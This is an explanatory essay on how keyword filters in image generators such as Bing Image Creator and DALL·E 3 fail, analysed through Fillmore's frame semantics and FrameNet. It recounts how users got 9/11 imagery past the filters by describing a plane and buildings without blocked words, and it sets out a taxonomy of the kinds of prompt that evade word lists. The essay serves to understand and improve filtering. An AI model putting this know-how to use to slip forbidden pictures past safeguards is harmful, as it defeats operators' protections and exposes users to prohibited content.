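# Frame semantics and the harmful scenes that keyword filters miss in text-to-image prompts

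## How does a keyword filter on an image generator work, and what can it miss?

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Companies that offer these generators to the public forbid some kinds of picture, such as graphic violence, and use automatic checks to stop people from making them. The simplest check is a keyword filter, which blocks any prompt that contains a word or phrase on a fixed list. A keyword filter costs almost nothing to run, and its owner can always find the word or phrase that triggered it. But it can miss a scene that the prompt describes without naming. For example, "Children in paper hats cheer as a girl blows out the candles on a cake" describes a birthday party without using the word "birthday" or "party".

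The linguist Charles Fillmore developed frame semantics, a theory of how a few words can call up a whole situation in a reader's mind. The theory seems like a natural explanation for what keyword filters miss, but whether it is the right one depends partly on how an image service processes a prompt.

### From prompt to picture

Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a company has banned pictures of birthday parties and a user types the sentence about the cake.

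The service first checks the text with a keyword filter, a prompt classifier (a trained model that scores a whole prompt as allowed or forbidden), or both. OpenAI built its image model DALL·E 3 into its chatbot ChatGPT. According to the model's safety document, the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI kept blocklists in several categories and ran classifiers on users' messages. ChatGPT could also refuse a request, and it rewrote the requests it accepted, removing the names of public figures and describing branded objects in generic terms. The image model therefore often received different text from what the user had typed.

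Next, a text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings, which steer the picture. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text or image, so that similar items lie close together. Embeddings can therefore show degrees of similarity, while a word list only shows whether an item matches. A good embedding should place the cake sentence near "a birthday party", although the two have almost no words in common.

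The vectors then go to a diffusion model, which makes the picture. In training, the model learns to predict the random noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and the vectors from the text encoder guide each step towards a picture that fits the prompt.

The last stage is the image checker, a model that inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI's checker for sexual content in DALL·E 3 used an existing image encoder to turn the picture into an embedding, and a small extra model to turn the embedding into a score. To train it, OpenAI needed many pictures labelled "safe" or "unsafe". It first ran the prompts through a text moderation tool and gave each picture its prompt's label. This worked badly because even a trained model's label for a prompt was a poor guide to what the picture would show,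 and flagged prompts could still produce safe pictures. OpenAI then corrected the labels with the help of a tool that scores the pictures themselves. On the test set where the checker had done worst, this raised its AUC from 73.9 to 81.1. (AUC is the chance, here in per cent, that a checker ranks a random forbidden picture above a random allowed one.)

The order of these stages is much the same today, but the checks have changed. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, a language model checks each request before it reaches the image generator. A second model, trained to reason about policy and the user's intent, checks both the input and the finished picture. The card mentions no word list. OpenAI tested the full system on prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. With the stronger of its two image models, 77.0% of the prompts led to a safe picture, the checks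 blocked 21.9%, and 1.09% would have resulted in a forbidden picture reaching the user. Because OpenAI made the test deliberately hard, the last figure does not estimate how often this happens in ordinary use.

### The keyword rule

Call the list *L*. For a prompt *p*, let *W*(*p*) be the set of all its single words and all its unbroken runs of words, ignoring capitals. The filter then follows one rule:

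block *p* if and only if *W*(*p*) ∩ *L* ≠ ∅

The filter blocks any prompt that shares at least one item with the list *L* and passes all others. For the birthday ban, let *L* contain "birthday", "party" and "party hat". The cake sentence contains none of these, so it passes. "A closed shop with a faded sign for birthday cards" contains "birthday", so the filter blocks it even though it doesn't describe a birthday party.

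Under this rule, only listed items count. If a prompt contains one, the filter blocks it and every longer prompt built around it, however innocent the added context. The filter also doesn't combine hints. Paper hats, candles, a cake and cheering children strongly suggest a birthday party to a human reader, but the rule gives them no weight, even together.

### The September 11 pictures

The best-known public example of this gap came from Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, which moved to DALL·E 3 in September 2023. Within days, people were posting pictures of cartoon and video-game characters flying an airliner toward the twin towers of the World Trade Center. The technology news site 404 Media broke the story on 4 October in *Bing Is Generating Images of SpongeBob Doing 9/11*, and its reporter made several such pictures herself. Her prompts described a plane and some tall buildings in everyday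 words, without naming the attacks or the towers.

Microsoft's content policy for the service prohibits content that "depicts an act of terrorism". This rule is about what a picture shows, so a list of words can only approximate it.

Journalists disagreed about where the forbidden scene came from. MobileSyrup's *Microsoft’s Bing AI creates images of Mickey, Kirby and more*, which summarised the 404 Media story, noted that the prompt had not mentioned New York either, but that the buildings still looked like the World Trade Center. On that account, the image model filled in what the prompt had left out. The games site Kotaku thought the buildings were generic skyscrapers and that human viewers "fill in the blanks". If so, the scene was in neither the prompt nor the picture, and viewers supplied it. Both sites were giving their impressions of a few pictures, and nobody seems to have shown the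 pictures to people who did not already know the joke.

Accounts also differ on which words Microsoft was blocking, and since when. Kotaku, writing on the same day as 404 Media, reported that "9/11", "Twin Towers" and "terrorism" were already on the banned list. Mezha.Media (2023), which also summarised the 404 Media story, gave the blocked phrases as "World Trade Center", "Twin Towers" and "9/11". The Verge's *Bing's AI image generator tries to block 'twin towers' prompts* (2023), published a day later, gave a different sequence of events. Some of its writers had made similar pictures. Its reporter then contacted Microsoft, tried again, and found "twin towers" blocked; a colleague got the same warning for "the World Trade Center". The Verge took this as a reaction by Microsoft, which would not say whether the block was new. *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content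 Featuring Cartoon Characters*, an entry with a machine-written summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, also places the block after the pictures.

Know Your Meme's *Bing AI Characters Doing 9/11* (2023), an entry in an encyclopedia of internet jokes, includes a screenshot of a picture dated 30 September whose prompt contained "9/11". By 4 October, 404 Media was getting an error for the same term. Microsoft therefore probably added "9/11" to its list of blocked terms between those dates, after the first pictures had spread and before the press wrote about them. The evidence on when "twin towers" and "World Trade Center" were blocked is weaker. 404 Media found both terms blocked the day before The Verge published, so The Verge's enquiry is unlikely to have caused the blocks, but how long they had been in place is unknown. For "terrorism", the only evidence is the reports by Kotaku and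 MobileSyrup. Know Your Meme also shows a picture, posted on 4 October, whose prompt contained "WTC". This is consistent with a block on "World Trade Center", because an abbreviation and a full name are separate items on a list, and the user may have made the picture earlier.

So there is no good evidence that Microsoft blocked any of these terms only after the first press report. Testers' conflicting results may also all be accurate, because the list changed quickly. 404 Media's *Bing Generates Disney Logos, Definitely Won't Incur Disney's Wrath* reports that the service refused the prompt "Disney" one morning in November 2023 and accepted it a few minutes later. This uncertainty does little to weaken the case, because the reporter got errors for all three names and still got her pictures from prompts without them.

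### What was doing the blocking?

It is less certain that a keyword filter was responsible. The investigative group Bellingcat tested the service that same week and described two checks in *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023). The first refused some prompts outright and, "based on experimentation", seemed to rely on a fixed list of words, because any prompt containing "Hitler", "Auschwitz" or "torture" failed. The second acted after the service had begun to make the picture and produced a different message, "Unsafe image content detected".

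Bellingcat inferred the list from how the service behaved. Its best evidence is that the service consistently blocked some notorious names but often let through less familiar names from the same history. A fixed list would behave like that, but so might a classifier trained mostly on the notorious names. When Microsoft first previewed the service in October 2022, it said that it screened prompts with both "blocklists and classifiers". So a word list was part of the system, and the September 11 prompts got past both the list and any other filters in place.

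They also got past the second check, since users received the pictures. A picture of a smiling cartoon character in a cockpit shows no blood or weapon, so an image checker that looks for visible signs of violence would find little to flag. To stop the picture, it would have to recognise the event.

A gap in a keyword filter does more harm when the image model is good enough to draw what gets through. Bellingcat found that Bing could reproduce a terrorist group's style of execution from a prompt that did not name the group, while three competing generators struggled to draw the same scene at all. Before the launch, OpenAI's testers had found that harmless words could produce pictures the company wanted to block, and OpenAI concluded that prompt checks needed to be backed up by other safeguards.

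### Julius Caesar and his cat

About a week before the September 11 story, 404 Media's *Et Tu, Bing?* reported the opposite mistake in the same service. Image Creator blocked every prompt that contained "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", including one in which Caesar was petting a cat, but it accepted "Caesar" or "Aurelius" alone. It also accepted Caligula, Nero and Commodus, whose histories are much bloodier, as well as Genghis Khan and Vlad the Impaler.

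A list containing the two full names would produce this pattern, because it would match either name anywhere in a prompt, regardless of the cat, but wouldn't match half a name. Still, nobody outside Microsoft established the cause. 404 Media wondered whether the system linked Caesar with a famous painting of his murder, which wouldn't explain Marcus Aurelius, or whether a craze for jokes about the Roman Empire had brought in enough requests to set off an abuse detector. Microsoft's spokesperson said only that the company might block prompts "that could be harmful even if not perceived that way".

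Similar errors occurred at other times. In March 2023, a day after Bing Image Creator launched, a user found that it flagged the word "Bing". Neowin's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator actually flagged "Bing" with a content warning* quotes Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive in charge, as replying, "We seem to be overblocking quite a bit". After Microsoft tightened the filters that October, Windows Central's *Bing Dall-E 3 image creation was great for a few days* reported that they were blocking even images from the service's own random-image button.

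### Misses and wrongful blocks

The September 11 pictures were a *miss*, meaning a forbidden scene that a filter lets through. Caesar with his cat was a *wrongful block*, meaning a harmless prompt or picture that a filter stops. If *F* is the set of prompts that describe a forbidden scene, and *B*(*L*) is the set of prompts that the keyword list *L* blocks, then the misses are the prompts in *F* but outside *B*(*L*), and the wrongful blocks are those in *B*(*L*) but outside *F*. Adding a term to the list can only enlarge *B*(*L*), so it never creates a miss or fixes a wrongful block. Removing a term can only shrink *B*(*L*), so it never creates a wrongful block or fixes a miss.

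Blocklists tend to grow in response to complaints. After a letter to the US Federal Trade Commission about offensive pictures from a later version of the service, Microsoft blocked several phrases, including "pro choice" and "pro life", according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue*. These are the ordinary names for the two sides of the American abortion debate, so the block also stops anyone who wants a plain campaign poster.

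Adding words to the list doesn't work for the September 11 prompts, because there is no sensible word to add. No company could run an image service that refused "plane" or "building", just as the birthday ban could not list "cake" without also blocking weddings. The prompts describe what can be called an *unnamed scene*, which readers picture even though the prompt contains no word on the filter's list. Readers easily infer the attacks from the plane and the buildings. How much of the filter's failure does Fillmore's account of that inference explain? Could a *frame-aware filter*, which would judge the situation a prompt describes, catch such scenes and still allow a harmless prompt like the one about Caesar petting his cat?

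## What does frame semantics say about how words bring a scene to mind?

Frame semantics began with a question about grammar. Charles Fillmore, who taught linguistics at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to explain what speakers know when they can use a verb like "open". Such a verb comes with other words that identify whoever does the opening, the thing that opens and perhaps a tool. By 1985 his answer had grown into a theory of how people understand whole texts, including what they leave unsaid.

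### Why Fillmore gave up a fixed list of roles

In "The Case for Case" (1968), Fillmore proposed that all languages share a short list of roles, which he called deep cases. *FrameNet at 25* (Boas, Ruppenhofer and Baker, 2024) illustrates them with "The janitor will open the door with this key", where the janitor is the Agentive (the one who acts), the door is the Objective (the thing acted on) and the key is the Instrumental. These roles make distinctions that the terms "subject" and "object" don't. *All roads lead to semantic frames* (Souza, Santos and Chishman, 2025) compares "John broke the window" with "The hammer broke the window". John and the hammer are both subjects, but John is the Agentive and the hammer is the Instrumental.

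Problems with the list of roles emerged during the 1970s. According to Boas and colleagues, linguists had no systematic way to decide how finely to divide the roles, and no reliable tests for telling one from another. Linguists also found sentences that broke the rule of one role per phrase. In a purchase, for example, the buyer receives the goods but also hands over the money, so no single general role describes what the buyer does. Fillmore compared his position to having a filing system in which the box labelled "MISCELLANEOUS" contains more than all the rest.

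Decades later, in *Border Conflicts* (2008), Fillmore gave another reason for avoiding the standard lists of roles. In "I replaced my stolen bicycle with a much cheaper one", the stolen bicycle is already gone and takes no part in the event, but nobody can understand the sentence without it. He argued that it makes more sense to call the two bicycles the Old and the New than to force them into general roles.

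He had reached the main idea by 1977, when he wrote that "meaning is relativized to scenes". Each type of situation has its own participants, and a word's meaning depends on knowledge of the situation it belongs to. For example, defining "alimony" as "money paid regularly by one person to another" would fit rent or a salary equally well. To understand the word, a person has to know about marriage, divorce and the legal duties that can follow. Petruck's 1996 handbook article *Frame Semantics* makes the same point with "tip", "ransom", "refund" and "child support", which are all sums of money but differ in the circumstances of the payment.

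In a 1976 paper that Souza and colleagues quote, Fillmore also compared the meaning of a word or text to "instructions addressed to a cartoonist or a film-maker". Such instructions limit what the picture can show without settling every detail, and people who write prompts for image generators now give them literally.

*Frame Semantics* (Fillmore, 1982), the fullest early statement of the theory, defined a frame as a system of concepts in which "to understand any one of them you have to understand the whole structure". When a text introduces one of the concepts, the others become available too. Fillmore meant "frame" to cover what other researchers called a schema, a script or a scenario. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky had already used "frame" in 1975 for a data structure that represents a stereotyped situation, and Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had described a "script" for the familiar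 sequence of events in a restaurant visit.

Fillmore modestly called the ideas in the 1982 paper "a set of warnings" about problems that a real theory would have to solve. Souza and colleagues report that formal linguists have since criticized frames as too loosely defined to yield systematic predictions. The criticism seems fair, because the theory is good at describing what a reader must know to understand a word but provides no procedure for predicting what a given frame contains.

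### The commercial transaction

Fillmore's standard example is the frame for buying and selling, whose elements are Buyer, Seller, Goods and Money. "Carla bought the computer from Sally for $100" mentions all of them. "Carla bought the computer" mentions only the Buyer and the Goods, but anyone who knows the verb also knows that there was a seller and a price.

Many verbs belong to this frame, and a speaker who chooses one of them also chooses which elements to put in the foreground:

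| Verb | Example, with optional parts in brackets | Foreground | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy | Carla bought the computer (from Sally) (for $100) | Buyer, Goods | Seller, Money |
| sell | Sally sold the computer (to Carla) (for $100) | Seller, Goods | Buyer, Money |
| pay | Carla paid Sally $100 (for the computer) | Buyer, Money, Seller | Goods |
| cost | The computer cost (Carla) $100 | Goods, Money | Buyer, Seller |

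The first three rows follow Petruck's analysis. The row for "cost" follows from the verb's grammar. The goods are the subject, the price comes after the verb, the buyer is optional, and the seller has no natural place. The adjective "expensive" behaves similarly. Boas and colleagues say it highlights the Goods and the large amount of Money.

"Buy" and "sell" describe the same event from two points of view, and the choice between them affects how readers interpret the rest of the sentence. For example, readers attribute the purpose to the buyer when someone buys a thing "in order to test it", but to the seller when someone sells things "in order to give the money to cancer research".

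A single word can also bring to mind earlier events that the text never mentions. Petruck repeats Fillmore's comparison of "land" and "ground", which can both refer to the dry surface of the earth. Readers understand a traveller's few hours "on land" as a break in a sea voyage, and a few hours "on the ground" as a break in a flight.

### Checklists and semantic fields

Fillmore developed frames partly in opposition to what he called checklist theories of meaning, in which a word's meaning is a set of conditions and the word applies to anything that meets them all. The usual example is "bachelor", with the conditions adult, male and unmarried. The Pope meets all three, but calling him a bachelor sounds wrong. On Fillmore's account, people understand "bachelor" against a simplified background in which men are expected to marry at around a certain age, and the word fits badly where that background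 doesn't apply.

A typical breakfast comes early in the day, follows a night's sleep and has its own menu, but Petruck points out that Americans still say "breakfast" when any one of these is missing. Someone who sleeps until the afternoon can have eggs and toast for breakfast at two. Someone who has been up all night can have breakfast at seven, and someone who slept normally can have a peanut butter sandwich for breakfast at seven. No item on this checklist is necessary, but people need to know the typical case to see why the word fits the exceptions.

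Semantic field theory, another rival, defined a word by its relations to other words in the same area of meaning, such as the position of "warm" between "hot" and "cool". Frame semantics defines a word by its relation to background knowledge, so a frame can exist even if the language has only one word for any part of it.

The difference matters when compiling a blocklist. A search for words close in meaning to "birthday" might return "anniversary" and "celebration". It would be less likely to return "candle" or "cake", which are objects found in the same situation.

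### Lexical units and frame elements

In 1997 Fillmore founded FrameNet, a project at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley that applies the theory to English vocabulary. Building this dictionary required stricter definitions than he had needed in his essays.

The basic entry in FrameNet is a *lexical unit*, a word or fixed phrase paired with one of its meanings. *FrameNet II*, the project's manual (Ruppenhofer, Ellsworth and colleagues, 2016), divides the verb "bake" into three lexical units. In "Michelle baked the potatoes", the verb belongs to a frame about applying heat. When Michelle bakes her mother a cake, it belongs to a frame about making food. In "The potatoes have to bake for more than 30 minutes", it belongs to a frame about absorbing heat. A keyword filter, by contrast, treats "party" as the same item in "birthday party" and "political party".

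A *frame element* is a role in a frame, such as Buyer or Goods, that a participant or prop can fill. In FrameNet's Revenge frame, an Avenger inflicts a Punishment on an Offender because of an Injury to an Injured_party. These five elements are *core* because there is no revenge without them. *Peripheral* elements, such as time, place and manner, can accompany almost any event. In "The bereaved family retaliated immediately", the word "immediately" adds a time, which is not part of what makes the event revenge.

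The manual also lists grammatical signs that an element is core. For example, speakers can't leave it out, or they can do so only when the listener knows what it refers to. "John arrived" makes sense only if the listener knows where he arrived, so the destination is a core element of arriving. FrameNet has a third class, extra-thematic, for phrases that place the event within some larger situation. An example is "in a penalty shootout" in a report that one team took revenge on another.

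Core elements are often missing from a sentence even though readers understand that they exist. FrameNet calls this *null instantiation* and distinguishes three kinds:

- In *definite* null instantiation, the context identifies the missing element. FrameNet's *Glossary* gives the example "Stephanie contributed $20", where the listener is expected to know which charity received the money.
- In *indefinite* null instantiation, people know only what type of thing is missing. "Molly rarely eats alone" implies food, probably a meal, but no particular dish.
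- In *constructional* null instantiation, the grammar of the sentence permits the gap. The command "Get even with her" has no subject, but the person addressed is plainly the avenger.

The first two kinds depend on the verb. People can say "Seymour arrived" but not "Seymour reached", and "eat" doesn't need an object, but "devour" does. Even two meanings of the same verb can differ. Petruck (2019) notes in *Meaning Representation of Null-Instantiated Semantic Roles in FrameNet* that someone who has donated to the Red Cross can say "I already gave", but someone who has given Sue a birthday present can't. She counts about 55,700 labels for missing elements in the database, roughly a quarter of them constructional.

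FrameNet therefore routinely deals with things that a sentence leaves unmentioned. In each of these cases, though, the sentence contains a word or phrase that belongs to the same frame as the missing thing. A reader who sees "contributed", for example, knows to look for a recipient.

### How frames connect

FrameNet links its frames through nine types of relation. Four of them show how knowledge of one situation can lead to another:

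- *Inheritance* means that one frame is a kind of another. Buying is a kind of getting, so whatever is true of getting in general is also true of buying. The Buyer corresponds to the Recipient in the more general frame.
- *Subframe* links a complex event to its parts. The frame for a criminal process has subframes for arrest, arraignment, trial and sentencing.
- *Precedes* puts the parts in order, with the arrest before the trial. The order can form a loop, as it does for being awake, falling asleep, sleeping and waking up.
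- *Causative* links causing something to the resulting change or state. "Drench" belongs to a frame about making things wet, and FrameNet connects it to the frame of "damp".

The commercial transaction needs several frames. Fillmore describes it as a transfer of goods and a transfer of money. "Buy" and "sell" have separate frames because they present the transfer of goods from different sides, and "pay" and "charge" do the same for the transfer of money. Another relation, *Perspective_on*, connects each point of view to the transfer it describes.

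For example, a birthday party frame might have subframes for lighting the candles, singing, blowing out the candles, eating the cake and opening presents, with *Precedes* relations to show their usual order. Readers who knew the frame could then recognise the whole event from a few of its parts.

### How FrameNet makes its entries

According to Boas (2025), FrameNet combines linguistic intuition with evidence from large text collections. Researchers start with a group of words that seem to share a background situation. They draft a definition of the frame and its elements, then check it against dozens or sometimes hundreds of real sentences, mostly from the British National Corpus and the American National Corpus. Words stay in the same frame only if they have the same elements and present the situation from the same point of view, so "buy" and "sell" are in different frames.

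A second group then annotates example sentences, marking the word they are describing, labeling the phrases that fill its frame elements, and recording any missing core elements. Software uses these labels to compile tables of the patterns in which the word occurs. The entry for "replace" lists 12 combinations of frame elements and 37 ways of expressing them grammatically.

In 2008 Fillmore counted just over 800 frames and wrote that nobody was ready to estimate how many there were altogether. By 2024 Boas and colleagues put the number at 1,224, of which 149 contain no words and exist only to connect other frames. The database covers more than 13,000 lexical units, and annotators have labelled more than 200,000 examples by hand.

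That is still a small part of English. In 2005 the linguists Patrick Hanks and James Pustejovsky looked up "spoil" in FrameNet and found only two meanings, one about rotting food and one about "spoiling for a fight", which together made up less than 3% of the verb's uses in the British National Corpus. Spoiling a child and spoiling an event were missing. Boas and colleagues reply that FrameNet proceeds frame by frame, so criticising its gaps is like criticising an alphabetical dictionary that has only got as far as "m". This is a reasonable defence of the method, but anyone using the database now still has to deal with the gaps.

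The shortage is greater for words that name ordinary objects, and picture prompts consist largely of words for visible objects. Ruppenhofer and colleagues explain that nouns such as "hat" and "tower" usually fill roles in frames that other words introduce, so FrameNet rarely selects them for annotation and leaves most of them to WordNet, a separate dictionary database.

There is also no single correct set of frames. According to the manual, other researchers could follow the same principles and produce a different FrameNet, perhaps with separate frames for eating and drinking, or for friends and spouses. The project's test for these choices is whether the result is useful.

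### Evoking and invoking

In "Frames and the Semantics of Understanding" (1985), Fillmore turned from single words to whole texts. He wanted to know what a hearer needs to work out which situation a sentence fits, whereas much of the semantics of the time dealt with the conditions under which a sentence would be true. He thought that hearers use what they know about the world as well as their knowledge of words and grammar.

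As Petruck summarises it, the paper distinguishes two ways a frame can become part of how someone understands a text. A text *evokes* a frame when one of its words or grammatical patterns is conventionally associated with that frame. An interpreter *invokes* a frame by fitting the text's contents into a pattern they already know.

Petruck gives this example:

> Julia will open her presents after blowing out the candles and eating some cake.

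No word in the sentence refers to a birthday, but readers with the right cultural background picture a birthday party, which means they have invoked the frame. If the sentence had "birthday presents" instead of "presents", the words themselves would evoke the same frame.

The sentence does evoke other frames. For example, "eating" evokes FrameNet's Ingestion frame, with Julia as the eater and the cake as the food. The reader may then look for one familiar situation that explains all the details. On their own, the presents might suggest Christmas, the cake a wedding, and the candles a power cut, but a birthday party explains all of them and their order.

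According to Ruppenhofer and colleagues, "cross-examine" evokes a courtroom session and an earlier round of questioning by the other side. The word can do this on its own because cross-examination is specific to trials. Mentioning that someone is eating cake isn't enough to evoke a birthday party, since people eat cake on all sorts of occasions.

An invoked frame is easier to give up than an evoked one. Suppose the next sentence is "It was Christmas Eve, and the power had just come back on." The reader drops the idea of a birthday party without sensing a contradiction. If the text had said "birthday presents", the reader would need some explanation for them.

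Invoking also depends more heavily on the reader. A person who knows English well but has never heard of birthday cakes with candles could understand every word of the Julia sentence and still miss the party. Such gaps can also appear between languages. Souza and colleagues cite a study that found that the American legal frame of arraignment has no direct equivalent in Brazilian Portuguese. They argue that the theory's sensitivity to culture is a strength, since meaning does vary in this way. But it also means there may be no single scene that a text brings to mind.

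In null instantiation, a sentence leaves out part of a frame that one of its words evokes. "Carla bought the computer" doesn't mention the seller, but "bought" evokes a frame that includes one. The Julia sentence is different because the birthday frame itself is missing, and no verb in the sentence has an empty slot for a birthday.

A word can evoke a scene without naming it. "Alimony" evokes divorce because nobody can understand the word without knowing what divorce is, yet a filter that listed only "divorce" would let "alimony" through. A word missing from the filter's list can therefore evoke an unnamed scene, or a reader can invoke one from a combination of ordinary details. Readers invoke the scene of the girl blowing out candles among children in paper hats, much as they do in the Julia example.

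The line between evoking and invoking is not always sharp. Fillmore's definition of evoking covers patterns as well as words, and small differences in wording can matter. He observed that "The children played on the bus" describes a bus in service, whereas if the children are playing in an abandoned bus without wheels, only "in the bus" works. Since a preposition can evoke a frame, a longer phrase such as "blowing out the candles" might too. Many English speakers probably associate it with birthdays even out of context. Petruck treats the Julia sentence as a clear case of invoking, but conventional associations vary in strength, and the definition of evoking sets no minimum.

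Fillmore's 1982 definition of a frame suggests a test: an expression evokes a frame if people can't understand it without knowing about the situation. "Alimony" evokes the divorce frame because the word makes no sense without divorce. "Candle" doesn't evoke the birthday frame because people can understand it without knowing about birthdays. By this test, "blowing out the candles" doesn't either, since people did that every night before electric light, although the phrase is now strongly associated with birthdays.

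Petruck's use of "evoke" and "invoke" shifts a little. When she discusses buying and selling, she writes that the words evoke the frame and the interpreter invokes it, as if both verbs described the same event. In the Julia example, she applies "invoke" to a case where no word evokes the frame. This narrower sense is the useful one for prompts, because it separates scenes that a better dictionary might detect from those that require an inference.

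The theory doesn't fully explain that inference. Petruck offers the Julia sentence as an illustration and reports no experiment on how readers interpret it. She also says that researchers still had to settle what frames contain, where their boundaries lie and how they interact. Without those answers, frame semantics can describe the frame a reader has invoked, but it can't predict how many clues the reader will need or which of several possible frames the reader will invoke.

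### What annotators leave out

FrameNet deals mainly with evoking. Its annotators label a phrase only if it is, in Fillmore's words, "in grammatical construction with the lexical unit". They ignore information about the event that appears elsewhere in the text, even when it seems obvious.

The manual illustrates the rule with "Smith was surprised when Lowry retaliated for the attack". "Retaliated" evokes the Revenge frame, with Lowry as the Avenger. Nothing in the grammar connects Smith to "retaliated", so annotators leave him unlabelled and record the Offender as a definite omission. Many readers would guess that Smith was the target of the retaliation, but he might be a bystander.

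Annotators make one narrow exception for inferences. If a doctor "managed to at least cure the epileptic", readers normally assume that the doctor cured the epilepsy. Annotators therefore label "the epileptic" as the Patient and, on a second layer, as the Affliction. They drop the Affliction label if the context shows that the doctor cured a cold instead.

The rule makes sense for a dictionary, which is meant to record how each word combines with others. Since 2004 the project has also annotated continuous texts. Annotators still describe these texts one word at a time, marking every word for which the project has a frame. This work makes up about a third of all the project's annotation and supplies training material for programs that label frames automatically.

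Ruppenhofer and colleagues recognise that readers infer more than FrameNet records. For example, "The Denver tight end caught the ball in the end zone" can report the same event as "Denver scored a touchdown". Anyone who knows American football will make the connection, but catching and scoring have no conventional link outside the game, so FrameNet doesn't group them. In other cases, its network of frames links the sentences indirectly. "You needed my help so I got on the bus" can mean roughly the same as "You needed my help so I came". "Bus" belongs to a frame for vehicles, which connects to motion, which connects to arriving. That chain is some evidence that the two sentences are equivalent, though boarding a bus does not guarantee arriving anywhere.

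The Julia sentence is closer to the touchdown example. Annotators following the rule would label Julia as the person who eats and the cake as what she eats, and would do the same for the opening and the blowing out. They would have no word to attach a birthday party to.

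## How much of a keyword filter's failure does frame semantics explain?

A keyword filter misses a harmful prompt when the prompt gets past the list but still leads a reader to picture the forbidden scene. The keyword rule is enough to explain why the prompt passes, since the filter allows any prompt without a listed item. Frame semantics is relevant to why the reader pictures the scene, because it concerns how readers understand a whole situation from a few words.

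If Fillmore was right about that, a company that bans a scene is in effect banning a frame, but its list contains only some of the words that evoke that frame. In *Encounters with Language* (2012), Fillmore imagined a program in which the word "revenge", or any of a dozen others in the same frame, would start a search for an avenger, an offender and a punishment. FrameNet's totals give a similar average of about twelve lexical units for each frame that contains any. A list with one word for each forbidden frame would therefore leave out around eleven others per frame. The share of prompts it missed could differ from eleven in twelve, because people use some words far more often than others.

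### Four kinds of miss

A *same-frame miss* happens when the prompt uses a word from the forbidden frame that the filter doesn't list. The frame that Ruppenhofer and colleagues describe for cooking with heat includes "bake", "boil", "broil", "simmer" and "steam". If a company banned pictures of cooking but listed only "boil", a prompt about simmering soup would pass. The words don't have to be synonyms. "Broil" and "steam" name different ways of cooking, but both evoke a cook, some food and a source of heat.

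A *linked-frame miss* happens when the prompt uses a word from a neighbouring frame, such as one for a cause, a stage or an aftermath. Collin Baker, FrameNet's project manager, gives an example of linked frames in *Frame Semantics in NLP* (2014), a volume of workshop papers from the Association for Computational Linguistics. FrameNet has separate frames for the hiring, employing and firing stages of a job. A keyword list that covered only the hiring frame would therefore miss "dismissed".

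FrameNet also links actions to their results. *Reframing FrameNet Data*, by Petruck, Fillmore and colleagues, describes two relations that the project added after reanalysing some of its frames. *Causative_of* links causing a change to the change itself, and *Inchoative_of* links the change to the state that follows. A reader could follow links like these from "a shattered window" back to the moment it broke. But a frame linked to a forbidden one isn't always forbidden itself. A rule against showing someone breaking a window might well allow a picture of the broken glass.

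Whether a miss counts as same-frame or linked-frame depends on how finely the dictionary divides its frames. Fillmore originally put "buy" and "sell" in one commercial frame, but FrameNet now gives them separate, linked frames. If a list contains "sell" but not "buy", the filter's failure to catch "buy" is a same-frame miss under the older analysis and a linked-frame miss under the newer one. The classification matters little, because the fix in both cases is to add the missing word to the list.

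In a *props-only miss*, the prompt mentions people and objects typical of the scene but no word that evokes it, so the reader has to invoke the frame. The Julia sentence works this way, and so do the prompts about a plane and some tall buildings that got past Bing's filters.

Finally, an *omitted-element miss* happens when a word in the prompt evokes a frame but the prompt doesn't mention the forbidden part of it. Suppose a company bans pictures of cakes and its filter blocks the word "cake". "A grandmother baking for the village fair" passes, although many readers will imagine a cake. Frame semantics explains why they expect some kind of food, because "baking" evokes a frame with a role for the food that someone makes. It doesn't determine whether they imagine a cake, a pie or a loaf of bread, which depends on what they know about village fairs.

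A picture can't leave such gaps open as easily as a sentence can. A picture of "She drinks some water" needs a glass, though the sentence doesn't mention one. In the ACL volume, Apoorv Agarwal, Daniel Bauer and Owen Rambow describe WordsEye, a system that turns text into pictures by arranging ready-made 3D models. To draw someone drinking, its developers had to extend FrameNet's Ingestion frame with a container of liquid for the drinker to hold.

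### What no list of words contains

Let *f* be the forbidden frame, *U*(*f*) the set of its lexical units, and *N*(*f*) the set of frames directly linked to it. The lexical units that lead to the scene, either directly or through one link, are then:

*E*(*f*) = *U*(*f*) ∪ ⋃ *U*(*g*), for all *g* in *N*(*f*)

In a same-frame or linked-frame miss, the prompt contains a lexical unit from *E*(*f*) whose written form is not on the keyword list. Adding that form to the list stops this miss and every later one that uses the same form. Frame semantics explains the most about these misses because linguists can work out which words belong to a frame without seeing any failed prompts. With a complete frame dictionary, a company could in principle find all these words before it had any users.

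A props-only prompt contains nothing from *E*(*f*), so a company could add every word in the set to its list and still miss the scene. To block the Julia sentence, the list would need a word like "cake", "candles" or "presents", none of which evokes a birthday on its own. Readers infer the party from the combination, and adding more lexical units to the list doesn't supply that inference.

One of Fillmore's examples shows the same limit. At Roger Schank's laboratory at Yale, he saw a system that collected facts from newspaper reports of traffic accidents. It had a checklist that included drivers, vehicles, streets and injuries, and Fillmore had the impression that it received only texts already known to be about accidents. He wondered whether the words in a text could supply the right checklist, so that nobody would have to choose the topic beforehand.

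Fillmore illustrates this with a news report in which a man in a pickup grabbed the steering wheel, the vehicle struck a tree, and he went to hospital. The report never uses "accident", "crash" or "collision". Fillmore's solution was to rely on the headline, since one such as "Fatal Accident on Highway 17" would evoke the frame. But readers don't need the headline, because they can infer an impact from the verb "strike" and a traffic accident from the pickup, the road, the tree and the hospital. A program that searched only for words like "accident" would find no match in the report itself.

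Katrin Erk, a computational linguist writing in the same ACL volume, encountered a related problem in an experiment on word meaning. She and her colleagues paid untrained people online to suggest one-word replacements for words in news and fiction. In one sentence, a character called Rakal growls "as if to caution his charges against false hope". For "charges", people suggested "prisoner", "underling", "crew" and "squad", among others. The word itself doesn't imply prisoners or a crew, so people must have drawn on the rest of the sentence.

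In FrameNet, a single word, fixed phrase or grammatical construction evokes each frame. Erk suggested that several words might instead "conspire" to make a frame relevant, and pointed to psychological research in which combinations of verbs and their arguments brought events to mind. Her suggestion fits the Julia sentence well. But she offered it as a way of looking at her data, and gave no rule for deciding which words, or how many, make a frame relevant.

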